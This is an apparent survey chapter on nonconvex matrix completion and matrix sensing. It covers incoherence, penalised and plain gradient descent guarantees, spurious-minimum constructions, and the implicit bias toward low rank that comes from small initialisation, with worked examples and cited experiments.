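In matrix completion, RIP fails as soon as a single entry is missing. Suppose a random sample includes each entry with probability p = 0.1, and we divide the squared error by p so that the average stretching factor is 1. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries all have the same size, the factor is almost certainly within 2% of 1. For a matrix with only one nonzero entry, the factor is 10 if the sample includes that entry and 0 otherwise.

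Sampling single entries therefore works well only for matrices whose weight is spread out. The usual condition for this is incoherence. Let the columns of U be the unit eigenvectors of M* with nonzero eigenvalues. M* is incoherent with constant μ if no row of U has squared length above μr*/n. The average squared length is r*/n, so μ is at least 1. For M* = zzᵀ with z of unit length, μ is n times the largest squared entry of z. A vector whose entries are all ±1/√n has μ = 1, while z = e₁ has μ = n. When z = e₁, M* has a single nonzero entry, so with p = 0.1 there is a 90% chance that every observed entry is zero.

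The sample must also include entries from every row. If a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has five known entries per row on average, placed at random, about seven rows have none, and no method can recover those. Avoiding empty rows in an n × n matrix takes on the order of n log n random entries.

Incoherence restricts M*, but a descent method can move to any X. If the entry in row i and column i is missing, the loss is the same at x = teᵢ for every t, however large, because the only nonzero entry of xxᵀ is the missing one. Under RIP, the loss would grow with t.

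### A penalty that makes the landscape benign

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, dealt with such points by adding a penalty on large rows,

λ Σᵢ max(‖Xᵢ‖ − α, 0)⁴,

where Xᵢ is row i of X. The cutoff α is several times larger than any row of an incoherent truth, so the penalty is zero at the correct answer and around it.

Their proof has one part for incoherent candidates and another for the rest. The first part starts from the fully observed loss, but it can't use the earlier calculation for that loss, which solved the critical-point equation exactly. With entries missing, nobody knows how to solve it. Ge and colleagues instead use facts that are sums over the entries. For rank one, with z of unit length, there are three:

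1. Multiplying the zero-gradient equation by x gives (zᵀx)² = ‖x‖⁴.

2. If the curvature along z is not negative, ‖x‖² + 2(zᵀx)² ≥ 1. Since (zᵀx)² is at most ‖x‖², this means that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3.

3. Multiplying the zero-gradient equation by z gives (zᵀx)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The first two facts rule out zᵀx = 0, so ‖x‖ = 1 and x is z or −z.

With a random sample, each of these sums is close to p times its full value, as long as no single term dominates it. No term dominates when x is incoherent, so an incoherent second-order critical point must lie close to z or −z. A separate local argument shows that it equals one of them exactly.

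The penalty handles the remaining candidates. At the largest entry xᵢ, the data term's gradient can favour increasing the entry's size with a strength at most proportional to xᵢ, while the penalty's gradient favours shrinking it with a strength of order xᵢ³. The two can cancel only if xᵢ is moderate, so every critical point has moderate entries, and a version of the first part applies to it.

For rank one, the only second-order critical points of the penalised loss are z and −z once p exceeds a constant times μ³ log^1.5(n)/n. For general rank with r = r*, every local minimum recovers M* given on the order of r⁶n log²n entries. The required number also includes powers of the incoherence and of q, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*, up to q⁸. The landscape of the penalised loss therefore explains why noisy gradient descent succeeds on it from any start.

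### Plain descent stays incoherent

Most people leave the penalty out, which seems to make little difference. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation*, compared three methods on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of rank 10, using 51 values of p between 0.01 and 0.1 and 50 random matrices for each value. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with a penalty began to succeed at almost the same value of p. A third method, which projects each iterate back onto the incoherent matrices, did slightly better.

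All three methods used a spectral start, which fills the missing entries with zeros, divides by p and takes the best rank-r approximation. The rescaled matrix equals M* on average, so this start is usually close to a correct factor. Ma and colleagues prove that if q is bounded and the sample contains on the order of μ³r³n log³n entries, plain gradient descent from this start converges to M* with high probability, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The rows of Xₜ stay close to those of a correct factor throughout.

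This is hard to prove because the iterates depend on the sample. The law of large numbers applies to a matrix chosen before the sample is drawn, but descent computes Xₜ from the same entries that the proof treats as random. The leave-one-out argument avoids this problem by using n hypothetical extra runs of descent. The l-th extra run uses the true values of all entries in row and column l, and the sampled entries elsewhere. It therefore does not depend on which entries of row l were sampled, so the law of large numbers applies to that row as if the iterate were fixed, which keeps row l of the extra run close to the truth.

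The real run and the extra run differ only in the data for one row and column, and descent near M* shrinks small differences, so the two runs stay close. Row l of the real run is then also close to the truth. Repeating this for every l shows that no row of Xₜ is too large. The next step therefore takes place where the loss is well curved, and the argument can start again from Xₜ₊₁.

The path theorem covers n + 1 particular runs from particular starting points. It does not cover a matrix that someone picks after looking at the sample, such as teᵢ with t large and the matching entry missing. A landscape theorem has to cover those matrices too, which is why Ge and colleagues needed the penalty. The path theorem does not settle whether the loss without the penalty has bad minima elsewhere.

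Cui and Xu (2026), in *Convexity in Disguise*, give another explanation of why gradient descent behaves well near the truth. The loss is flat along rotations of X, so they add (λ/4)‖ZᵀX − XᵀZ‖² to it, where Z is a correct factor, and show that the sum is strongly convex near Z. If we first rotate X to be as close to Z as possible, the gradient of the added term is zero. Plain descent therefore takes the same steps, up to a rotation, as descent on a strongly convex function. The result requires a good starting point and, in problems like completion, a separate proof that the iterates remain incoherent.

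### Other starts and other shapes

Kim and Chung (2022), in *Rank-1 Matrix Completion with Gradient Descent and Small Random Initialization*, proved that for rank one, plain descent also succeeds from a small random vector, so a computed start isn't essential. They compared the run with an imaginary one that starts at the same point but uses every entry. The imaginary run always stays a combination of the starting vector and z, which are both spread out, so its iterates stay incoherent up to a logarithmic factor. The difference between the two runs stays small, both in length and in its largest entry, until the real run arrives near z or −z. At the sparsest sampling the theorem covers, the starting vector's length must be at most about n^(−1/4) times the length of the answer, but it can be larger with more entries.

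Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, extended this to higher ranks, including search ranks above the true one. They loosened the leave-one-out argument so that the early iterates no longer have to be near M*. Their theorem requires the starting point to overlap substantially with the column space of M*. They verify this for a Gaussian start when the search rank is at least n/2, and for a spectral start at any search rank from r* upwards. At the exact rank, their guarantee therefore relies on a scaled-down spectral start. Together, the two papers cover a random start at the exact rank only when that rank is one.

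For rectangular matrices, *Nonconvex Rectangular Matrix Completion via Gradient Descent without ℓ₂,∞ Regularization* (Chen, Liu and Li, 2019) removed the penalty on large rows but kept the one that balances the two factors, U and V. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the balancing penalty too. Gradient flow keeps UᵀU − VᵀV constant, so factors that start balanced stay balanced. The 2025 paper shows that this is still nearly true for gradient descent with finite steps. On 1,200 × 800 matrices of rank 10 with a fifth of the entries known, runs with and without the balancing penalty converged almost identically. The number of known entries assumed in the paper's theorem grows as q¹⁶.

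| Result | Method and start | Entries, for fixed μ and q |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Penalised loss, any start | r⁶n log²n |
| Ma and colleagues | Plain descent, spectral start | r³n log³n |
| Kim and Chung | Plain descent, small random start, rank one | n log²²n |
| Ma and Fattahi | Plain descent at the exact rank, shortened spectral start | r⁹n log⁸n |
| Cai and colleagues | Riemannian descent, multi-stage start | rn log²n |

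The last row comes from *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (Cai, Lu and You, 2026). Its method moves along the surface of rank-r matrices instead of adjusting factors, and builds its starting point in stages. The method's requirement matches the best possible growth in n and r, up to logarithms. Nobody has yet proved this for plain gradient descent on the factored loss.

These counts are far too pessimistic for matrices of ordinary size. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, μ³r³n log³n is about 330 million even with μ and the unknown constant set to 1, but the matrix has only a million entries. Plain descent recovered such a matrix from about 100,000 entries. Under similarly favourable assumptions, n log²²n exceeds the number of entries in the matrix unless n is above roughly 10⁴⁴. (Kim and Chung say they did not try to optimise the logarithms and about half could be removed.) The theorems identify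 a mechanism that works for large enough matrices. It plausibly also explains the success at n = 1,000, but that is an extrapolation.

### Three rows and one weak link

All of this assumes that the sample is random. Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems*, instead fixed the pattern of known entries and chose a truth to go with it. In their first example the known entries are those on the diagonal and next to it. The smallest case of interest has M* = zzᵀ with z = (1, 0.1, 1):

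| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | ? |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| ? | 0.1 | 1 |

Recovering the missing corner is easy. The first diagonal entry gives x₁ = 1 (or −1, which leads to the same matrix). Dividing 0.1 by x₁ gives x₂ = 0.1, and dividing the next 0.1 by x₂ gives x₃ = 1, so the corner is x₁x₃ = 1. The same procedure works for matrices of any size, as long as no entry of z is zero.

Gradient descent has to minimise

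f(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + (x₂² − 0.01)² + (x₃² − 1)² + 2(x₁x₂ − 0.1)² + 2(x₂x₃ − 0.1)².

The diagonal entries fix the size of x₁ and x₃ but not their signs. Only the weak middle entry connects the two signs, so getting one of them wrong raises the loss very little. At (1, 0, −1), which fills the corner with −1, the loss is 0.0401. The gradient there is exactly zero and the three curvatures are about 7.4, 8 and 8.5, so the point is a strict local minimum, with none of the flat directions that complicated the 2 × 2 example at the RIP threshold. Any path out must take x₁ or x₃ through zero, and the lowest pass is a saddle near (1, 0.1, −0.01) or one of its mirror images, where the loss is about 1.02, roughly 25 times the loss at this local minimum.

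The middle entry doesn't have to be very small. If the truth is (1, ε, 1), the point (1, 0, −1) remains a strict local minimum for every ε between 0 and 1.

### Exponentially many bad minima

In the n × n version, the odd-numbered entries of z are near 1 and the even-numbered ones are near 0. If the even-numbered entries are exactly 0, the data don't constrain the relative signs of the odd-numbered ones. For n = 20 there are ten odd-numbered entries, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns fit the data perfectly, and each is a strict minimum. If the even-numbered entries are instead slightly nonzero, the data determine M*, and only z and −z still fit perfectly. But a small change in the loss moves a strict minimum slightly without removing it, so the other 1,022 become spurious minima. In general, there are at least 2^⌈n/2⌉ − 2 spurious minima.

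Observing more entries does not necessarily help. For n = 20, a sample containing the diagonal and every entry in an even row or column includes 310 of the 400 entries, yet the loss can still have 1,022 spurious minima. Yalcin and colleagues also construct a case with a spurious minimum in which only one entry and its mirror image are missing. In that case, nearly all of the weight of z is in two entries, so z is far from incoherent for large n.

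The other two examples, however, are incoherent, with μ close to 2, and the entries of their bad minima are nearly the same size as those of the truth. The penalty of Ge and colleagues is therefore zero at these minima and cannot remove them, and keeping the iterates incoherent does not prevent them from reaching these minima. These examples violate the assumption that the observed entries are a random sample. The missing entries are exactly those that pair one strong entry of z with another. For n = 20 there are 45 such pairs, and a random sample of half the matrix would miss them all with probability 2⁻⁴⁵.

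Together, these spurious minima can attract almost every random start. With the even entries at 0, changing the sign of any xᵢ leaves the loss the same, so the basins of the 2^⌈n/2⌉ minima are mirror images. Gradient flow from a rotationally symmetric random start, such as a Gaussian, therefore reaches each minimum with equal probability. Yalcin and colleagues prove that a small enough change to z barely alters these probabilities. Gradient flow then succeeds with probability of order 2^(−n/2), or about 1 in 500 for n = 20. The same holds for gradient descent with small enough steps. The theorem gives no explicit bound on how small the even entries must be, and the required size may shrink as n grows.

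In their experiments with n = 20 and rank one, they set a chosen group of entries of z to 1 and the rest to 0, then added a random vector of length γ. The patterns of known entries were random, except that they never included a pair from the chosen group. For each of 100 values of γ up to 0.5, they ran gradient descent from 300 random starts. When γ was small, the success rate was below 2^(1−s), where s is the number of entries in the group. With s = 10, that means fewer than one success in 300 runs on average, which is too few runs to measure the rate, though enough to establish that it is tiny.

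For most instances, the success rate rose considerably once γ passed about 0.2. Yalcin and colleagues relate this to how far the data are from the nearest data that more than one matrix of the right rank would fit. In the three-row example this distance is at most about 0.2 (the square root of 0.0401), because the truth (1, 0, 1) would produce the same known entries as (1, 0, −1). They suggest that a larger distance makes the problem easier for descent, but do not prove it. A higher success rate does not show that the bad minima have disappeared, because a basin can shrink long before its minimum is gone. In the three-row example, the bad minimum survives until ε = 1.

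### When extra entries do harm

The same three-row example shows how additional correct data can make the landscape worse. Suppose only the middle row and column are known, so the two diagonal 1s are missing. The remaining entries still determine M*, because 0.01 gives x₂ = 0.1, and dividing the other known entries by x₂ gives x₁ and x₃. Yalcin and colleagues prove that when only one row and the matching column are known and z has no zeros, every second-order critical point recovers M*.

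At (1, 0, −1) the gradient is still zero, but the curvature along z = (1, 0.1, 1) is now −0.04. Moving in that direction shrinks x₃ towards zero, from where it can change sign. Nothing penalises this, since no measurement depends on the size of x₃ alone. Adding the two diagonal entries introduces a penalty that holds x₁ and x₃ at size 1. That size is correct, but the penalty also stops x₃ from crossing zero to reach the right sign, so the strict saddle becomes a strict minimum. For larger matrices, adding the whole diagonal can create exponentially many bad minima in a loss that had none.

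### What is proved for SGD

The failure theorem covers gradient flow and methods that follow it closely. Yalcin and colleagues point out that SGD does not follow it closely. They expect SGD to fail with high probability too, but have not proved it. They argue that when the even entries of z are 0, the symmetry between the minima applies to SGD as well, so it should reach each of them equally often. A small change to z should not alter SGD's path much.

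The three-row case supports this expectation. At (1, 0, −1), the gradient from any single known entry is either zero or points along x₂, because x₂ = 0 and the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₃ already fit. Sampling noise there therefore moves only x₂, but escape requires x₁ or x₃ to change sign. The noise can affect x₁ and x₃ only after x₂ has moved away from zero, and it must then carry the iterate over a barrier 25 times as high as the loss at the minimum. With small steps, this should take an extremely long time.

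## Few measurements and a full-size factor: the role of small initialisation

In most of the cases so far, descent risked stopping at a point with positive loss. That risk disappears if X has as many columns as rows, because XXᵀ can then be any positive semidefinite matrix and the loss has no spurious local minima for any measurements. But with few measurements, many matrices have zero loss, so descent can reach one of them without finding M*.

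A 2 × 2 matrix M with the single measurement 2M₁₁ + M₂₂ = 2 is enough to show the problem. Both diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 2) fit, and so does every mixture of the two. Gradient flow from X = αI keeps X diagonal, and the logarithm of its first entry changes twice as fast as that of the second. It follows that M₂₂ = α√M₁₁ at all times, so the start determines where the run ends:

| Start α | Final M₁₁ | Final M₂₂ | Trace |
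|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.781 | 1.390 |
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.098 | 1.049 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.0010 | 1.0005 |

All three results fit the data perfectly. As α shrinks, the result approaches diag(1, 0), the fit with the smallest trace. This limit equals M* if M* = diag(1, 0), but not if M* = diag(0, 2), which also has rank one. Small initialisation biases gradient descent towards some fits over others, so recovery depends on whether M* is the fit that descent approaches.

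### Recovery with no limit on the rank

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues took 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 positive semidefinite matrix M* of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 distinct entries, so the measurements leave 975 dimensions undetermined. Gradient descent on a full-size factor, started near zero and run with small steps, still reached zero loss at a matrix close to M*. It also did well when the eigenvalues of M* decayed gradually instead of dropping to zero after the second.

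Two controls show that the data alone did not determine this outcome. The first ran projected gradient descent directly on M, keeping it positive semidefinite, and also reached zero loss, but far from M*. The second, for factors with fewer than 50 columns, ran factored gradient descent from a start computed from that bad solution and ended at another bad solution. This second control used the same loss and algorithm as the successful runs, so the different result came from the start.

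They also tried real data, about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, with 943 columns in each factor and a start of size 0.001:

| | Smallest nuclear norm that fits | Factored descent | Descent on the matrix itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out ratings | 0.288 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| Nuclear norm | 8,391 | 8,876 | 20,912 |

The tendency to reach a small nuclear norm weakens as the initialisation gets larger. Gunasekar and colleagues considered 150,000 small completion problems, each with four known entries of a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. Most runs ended with almost the smallest possible nuclear norm when the initialisation had size 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³, but not when it had size 1.

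Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, tested how the size of the initialisation affects recovery of M*, using M* of rank 5 and 5nr* measurements. From X = I, the relative error on the measurements fell below 10⁻⁴ while the relative distance to M* stayed around 10⁻¹. Smaller initialisations narrowed the gap between these two errors. From X = 0.01I, the distance to M* was still falling after 100,000 steps, so early stopping was not needed to avoid overfitting. On an instance with n = 100, SGD from X = I, drawing one example at a time, reduced the training error to 10⁻⁷ but left a large error on new data, much as full-batch descent did.

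### Why a tiny start favours a few directions

Divide the loss by 4, so that gradient flow becomes Ẋ = −SX with S = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(XXᵀ − M*). While X is tiny, XXᵀ is negligible and S is nearly the constant matrix −𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*). After t steps of size η, gradient descent has therefore reached approximately

Xₜ ≈ (I + η𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*))ᵗ X₀.

This is power iteration, the classical way to find a matrix's leading eigenvectors by multiplying by it repeatedly. The spectral start used for matrix completion also comes from the leading eigenvectors of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*), so descent from a tiny random start computes something similar on its own. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) made this comparison precise.

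The later course of a run is easiest to see when every entry is known. From X₀ = αI, each eigenvector of M* then evolves separately. If its eigenvalue is λ and X contains it with size u,

u̇ = λu − u³.

With α = 0.001, the cubic term is negligible at first and u is about 0.001e^(λt). At that rate, the direction with λ = 4 reaches its full size of 2 near t = 1.9, and the direction with λ = 1 reaches its full size of 1 near t = 6.9. By then a direction with λ = 0.1 has only doubled, to 0.002, and a direction with λ = 0 has not grown.

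With few measurements, 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*) also has false directions, whose eigenvalues come from the incomplete measurements and not from M*. They grow too, but more slowly, and they stop once the true directions fit the data, because S is then close to zero. Suppose the true direction has eigenvalue 1 and a false one has eigenvalue s < 1. The true direction takes about ln(1/α) time to reach full size, and by then the false one has reached α^(1−s). With s = 0.3, the false direction reaches 0.2 for α = 0.1 but only 0.008 for α = 0.001. A smaller α lengthens the wait only modestly, because the time grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

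This also explains why descent on the matrix itself does so badly. Its first step from zero is a multiple of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*), which contains the false directions in full proportion. In the factored version, a false direction must grow from almost nothing by repeated multiplication. Li and colleagues compared the two methods for rank one, using 5n to 35n measurements. The factored method recovered M* accurately throughout. Projected descent did much worse, and worse still as n rose from 100 to 150.

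This account of the early phase holds only if true directions grow clearly faster than false ones. If the nonzero eigenvalues of M* all equal 1, the largest false eigenvalue is about √(2nr*/m), by a standard estimate for Gaussian measurements. That is 0.1 for m = 200nr*, but about 0.8 for the 3nr* measurements that Gunasekar and colleagues used. With so few measurements, false directions grow almost as fast as true ones at first, and gradient descent must later remove most of what has accumulated in them.

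### What the recovery theorems assume

Li and colleagues proved that this mechanism works for the full-size factor. If 𝒜 satisfies RIP at rank 4r* with a small enough constant δ, gradient descent started from α times any orthogonal matrix reduces the squared error ‖XXᵀ − M*‖² to order α√n. The required δ shrinks like 1/√r*, up to logarithms and powers of the eigenvalue ratio q. Gaussian measurements meet this condition once their number m is of order nr*², up to the same factors.

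The proof splits X into a part along the columns of M* and a remainder. For rank one:

1. While the true part is less than half its final size, it grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step.

2. The remainder grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2ηδ per step, plus a leak from the true part of at most 2ηδ times that part's size.

3. The true part therefore reaches half size after about log(1/α)/η steps, and over that time the remainder stays of order δ. A sharper version of the argument, needed for higher ranks anyway, makes the final error depend on α instead of δ.

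The iterates stay close to low-rank matrices throughout, so RIP at low rank is enough even though X has n columns. Landscape theorems need RIP at rank r + r*, which is impossible with few measurements when r = n.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi extended the guarantee to every search rank above r*, requiring RIP only at rank 2r* + 1. They divide the run into three phases, which are power iteration, growth of X away from the saddle at the origin, and rapid convergence towards M*. Adding columns to X shortens the first phase because a random start then overlaps more with the right directions. The final error is proportional to α^(21/16), and the number of steps grows only like log(1/α).

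However, the theorem requires an extremely small initialisation. For a full-size factor with q = 4, the bound on α includes a multiplier of 8⁻²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Experiments succeed with initialisations of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, so the theorem identifies the mechanism, but its condition is far stricter than practice requires. It also bounds the error at a particular step and does not show that the run converges to M* if it continues.

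In their literature review in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report that a more detailed analysis by Jin and colleagues (2023) showed that gradient descent from a small initialisation learns the eigenvectors incrementally.

### Smallest nuclear norm or lowest rank?

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that if gradient flow from αX₀, with X₀ of full rank, ends at a perfect fit, and if that fit tends to a limit as α goes to zero, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite fits. (For such matrices the nuclear norm is the trace.) The conjecture would apply even with too few measurements to recover the matrix. With only 25 measurements of the 50 × 50 matrix, gradient descent still tended towards fits of low nuclear norm.

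They proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices commute, that is, AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair, and X starts at αI. All the Aᵢ then share the same eigenvectors, and along the k-th of them XXᵀ has eigenvalue α²exp(2gₖ), where gₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of some weighted sum of the Aᵢ. For this eigenvalue of XXᵀ to stay nonzero as α shrinks, gₖ must be about log(1/α). Dividing the weighted sum by log(1/α) therefore gives a matrix with eigenvalue 1 in every direction where XXᵀ stays nonzero and at most 1 in the others. A solution has the smallest nuclear norm exactly when such a matrix exists. In the 2 × 2 example, half of A = diag(2, 1) is such a matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2.

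The weights come from accumulating the residuals, but the proof does not use this fact. It therefore also covers SGD with infinitesimal steps, so when the measurement matrices commute, sampling only some of the measurements at each step does not change which fit the algorithm selects.

The argument fails when the measurement matrices do not commute. Short steps along A₁, A₂, −A₁ and −A₂ then no longer return X to its starting point, and a suitably irregular sequence of residuals could repeat such loops to move X close to any positive semidefinite matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues expected actual residuals to be too smooth for this. In some experiments they did see small gaps between the nuclear norm that gradient descent reached and the smallest possible one, which they thought could be numerical error or could mean that the conjecture needed weakening.

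*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) extended the commuting theorem to products of any number of factors. The theorem predicts the same answer at every depth, but in the paper's experiments, training deeper products gave matrices of lower rank when data were scarce, sometimes with a higher nuclear norm. This made the nuclear norm less convincing as a full explanation.

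Li, Luo and Lyu, in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), argued that gradient flow from a vanishing start follows a greedy procedure. It fits the data as well as it can with rank one, adds another direction only if some loss remains, and so on. They used this to construct counterexamples to the conjecture. The following completion problem shows how the two rules can differ:

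| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| ? | ? | 2 | ? |
| 1 | 2 | ? | ? |
| 2 | ? | ? | ? |

The leading eigenvector of this table, with zeros for the unknown entries, has the form (a, b, a, b). As the initialisation shrinks to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin in that direction and keeps that form. The only nonzero critical points of that form are (1, 2, 1, 2) and its negative, which both fit perfectly, so the flow stops at a rank-one matrix with trace 10. But there is a rank-two fit with trace 8, which has 1 instead of 4 in the missing entry in row 2, column 4. No fit can have a smaller trace, because an off-diagonal entry of 2 means the two matching diagonal entries add up to at least 4, and there are two such pairs.

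In 2020, Razin and Cohen gave a related example, a 2 × 2 matrix with a missing top left entry, off-diagonal entries of 1 and a bottom right entry of 0. The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0. Gradient flow on UVᵀ from U = V = αI keeps the determinant positive, so the missing entry must grow without bound as the known entries approach their targets. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity while its second singular value goes to zero. This does not contradict the conjecture, which assumes that the flow converges. The 3 × 3 search discarded problems of this kind, since no positive semidefinite matrix has these entries.

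When δ is small enough, M* is both the lowest-rank fit and the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, so both rules recover it. The two rules give different answers when the data are scarce or structured. In those cases the greedy account is better supported, though it describes the path descent takes rather than a quantity that descent always minimises. The film ratings fit this account loosely. Factored descent ended with a nuclear norm 6% above the minimum and predicted the held-out ratings slightly better than the minimum-norm fit did.

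### More factors

The same calculation shows why depth sharpens the preference for low rank. With three factors that all start at αI and every entry known, a direction with eigenvalue λ obeys u̇ = u²(λ − u³), where u is its size in each factor. While u is small, 1/u falls at the constant rate λ. Again let a true direction have eigenvalue 1 and a false one 0.8, with α = 0.001:

| | Two factors | Three factors |
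|---|---|---|
| Time for the true direction to reach full size | about 7 | about 1,000 |
| Size of the false direction in each factor by then | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Its contribution to the product | 0.06 | about 10⁻⁷ |

From the same initialisation, the deeper product suppresses the false direction far more strongly, but gradient descent takes much longer. Li, Luo and Lyu likewise found that with three or more factors, the greedy behaviour depends much less on an extremely small initialisation.

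When every entry of the target is known, the product is close to low rank for only part of the run. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (Wang and Chou, 2026) studies this case for any number of factors. In the two-factor example with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.1, the product is close to rank two soon after t = 7. The third direction reaches half its final weight only near t = 58, and the product then approaches the full target. Wang and Chou give conditions on the gaps between eigenvalues that guarantee such a low-rank interval, and prove that it still occurs when the target contains small errors. If the small eigenvalues are noise, stopping inside the interval removes most of them. With few exact measurements, there is no need to choose a stopping time, because growth stops when the product fits the data.

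### When only one matrix fits

In *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*, Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018) questioned whether there is more than one matrix that descent could recover from the measurements. XXᵀ is always positive semidefinite, and this condition alone can rule out every matrix that fits the measurements except M*.

The three-row completion example from the previous section is a case where it does. Its known entries are the diagonal (1, 0.01, 1) and the neighbouring entries, both 0.1. However many columns X has, the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of its rows, and the neighbouring entries are the inner products of adjacent rows. The first two rows have lengths 1 and 0.1 and inner product 0.1, so they must point in the same direction, and so must the second and third. The first and third rows therefore share a direction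 and both have length 1, so they are equal and the missing corner has to be 1.

Gradient descent can get stuck at (1, 0, −1) when the factor has one column. With three columns, the loss has no bad second-order critical points and M* is its only perfect fit, so gradient descent recovers M* from almost every start, large or small. The same is true for a chain of any length whose entries are all nonzero, including cases where the one-column loss has exponentially many bad minima.

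Geyer and colleagues prove uniqueness for a broader class of measurements. They assume that some weighted sum B = Σφᵢ Aᵢ is positive definite. Every fit M then has the same value of ⟨B, M⟩, namely Σφᵢyᵢ. After a change of coordinates that turns B into the identity, all positive semidefinite fits have the same trace, and so the same nuclear norm. If the fit of smallest nuclear norm is unique in those coordinates, it is the only positive semidefinite fit.

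They apply this to Wishart matrices, which have the form ZᵀZ with Z Gaussian and are positive definite when Z has enough rows. The last step of their proof uses a version of RIP that these matrices can't satisfy with a fixed constant below 1 for all n, because a Wishart matrix of the kind they use measures xxᵀ roughly √n times as strongly as a difference xxᵀ − yyᵀ of the same size. Their experiments are better evidence. For a 15 × 15 matrix of rank one, ordinary least squares needed all 120 measurements, but least squares restricted to positive semidefinite matrices came close to M* with far fewer.

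They also simulated quantum state tomography, where the unknown matrix has rank one and trace 1. With 1,536 measurements of a 128 × 128 matrix, three convex methods with different criteria for choosing among fits all ended within 0.001 of M*. One of them, least squares with no criterion beyond positive semidefiniteness, had an error of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Gradient descent ended with an error of 0.014 when the factor was full-size and 2 × 10⁻⁵ when it had a single column. In this application the data largely determine which matrix is recovered, and the extra columns mainly slow descent down.

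But uniqueness cannot explain the experiments with Gaussian measurements. Gaussian matrices have no tendency to be positive, and a standard result on random subspaces says that M* is typically the only positive semidefinite fit once m exceeds

n(n + 1)/2 − (n − r*)(n − r* + 1)/4.

For n = 50 and r* = 2, this comes to 687 measurements, but Gunasekar and colleagues used only 300. Their projected gradient descent found bad fits, as did Li and colleagues' gradient descent from large initialisations. For data like these, recovery depends on which fit the algorithm finds.

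### Drawing factors at random until one fits

Perhaps most perfect fits are good ones, and gradient descent is just one way of finding a typical fit. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* by comparing gradient descent with Guess & Check, which draws all the factors at random, discards them unless the loss is below a fixed threshold, and repeats until a draw passes. Guess & Check follows no optimisation path, so its only bias towards particular fits comes from the distribution it draws from.

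In a product of several factors, the width is the inner dimension and the depth is the number of factors. As the width grows, Guess & Check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. A product of wide random factors approaches a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. In such a matrix, the parts that the measurements determine are independent of the parts they leave undetermined, so selecting draws that fit the measurements gives no information about the rest. For Gaussian factors, the advantage of Guess & Check over a random draw is at most of order 1/√width.

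Depth has the opposite effect. The probability that a fitting draw is far from M* falls like 1/depth if M* has rank one and size 1, the measurements satisfy RIP at rank two, and each draw is rescaled so that the product has size 1. This is because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one, and under RIP a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements must be close to M*. Deep random products are nearly rank one whatever M* is, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same success when M* has rank two.

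The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, and eight trials per setting. With two factors, Guess & Check got worse as the width increased, until it matched random draws, while gradient descent from a small start did well at every width. With width five and up to ten factors, Guess & Check improved with depth and approached gradient descent. (Descent did less well when a leaky ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, acted between the factors.)

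The choice of algorithm thus demonstrably matters for wide products with two factors. The starting point matters too. The theorem that Alexander and colleagues cite for gradient descent requires initial entries with variance below a constant times width^(−27/2), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at width five, while Guess & Check draws factors of ordinary size. Given what Li and colleagues saw when starting from X = I, gradient descent would probably lose much of its advantage if it started from factors of ordinary size. The result for wide factors also fixes the loss threshold in advance, so it does not rule out that a stricter threshold at each width would make Guess & Check succeed.

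### Exact convergence and other ways to select

A small start also lets gradient descent reach a small error despite the slowdown that spare columns cause. In a direction where M* has eigenvalue zero, u̇ = −u³, so u² = 1/(1/α² + 2t). With α = 1, u² takes about 500,000 units of time to fall to 10⁻⁶, whereas with α = 0.001 it starts at that value. Theorems that assume a small start can therefore guarantee a small error quickly, even though exact convergence is slow.

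Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*, remove this slowness by writing the candidate as QΘQᵀ, where Q has orthonormal columns and Θ is a small symmetric matrix, and updating directions and sizes separately. When the method starts from a random Q of ordinary size, its error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. By an earlier lower bound, the error of plain gradient descent can shrink no faster than 1/t. Extra columns in Q make the new method faster.

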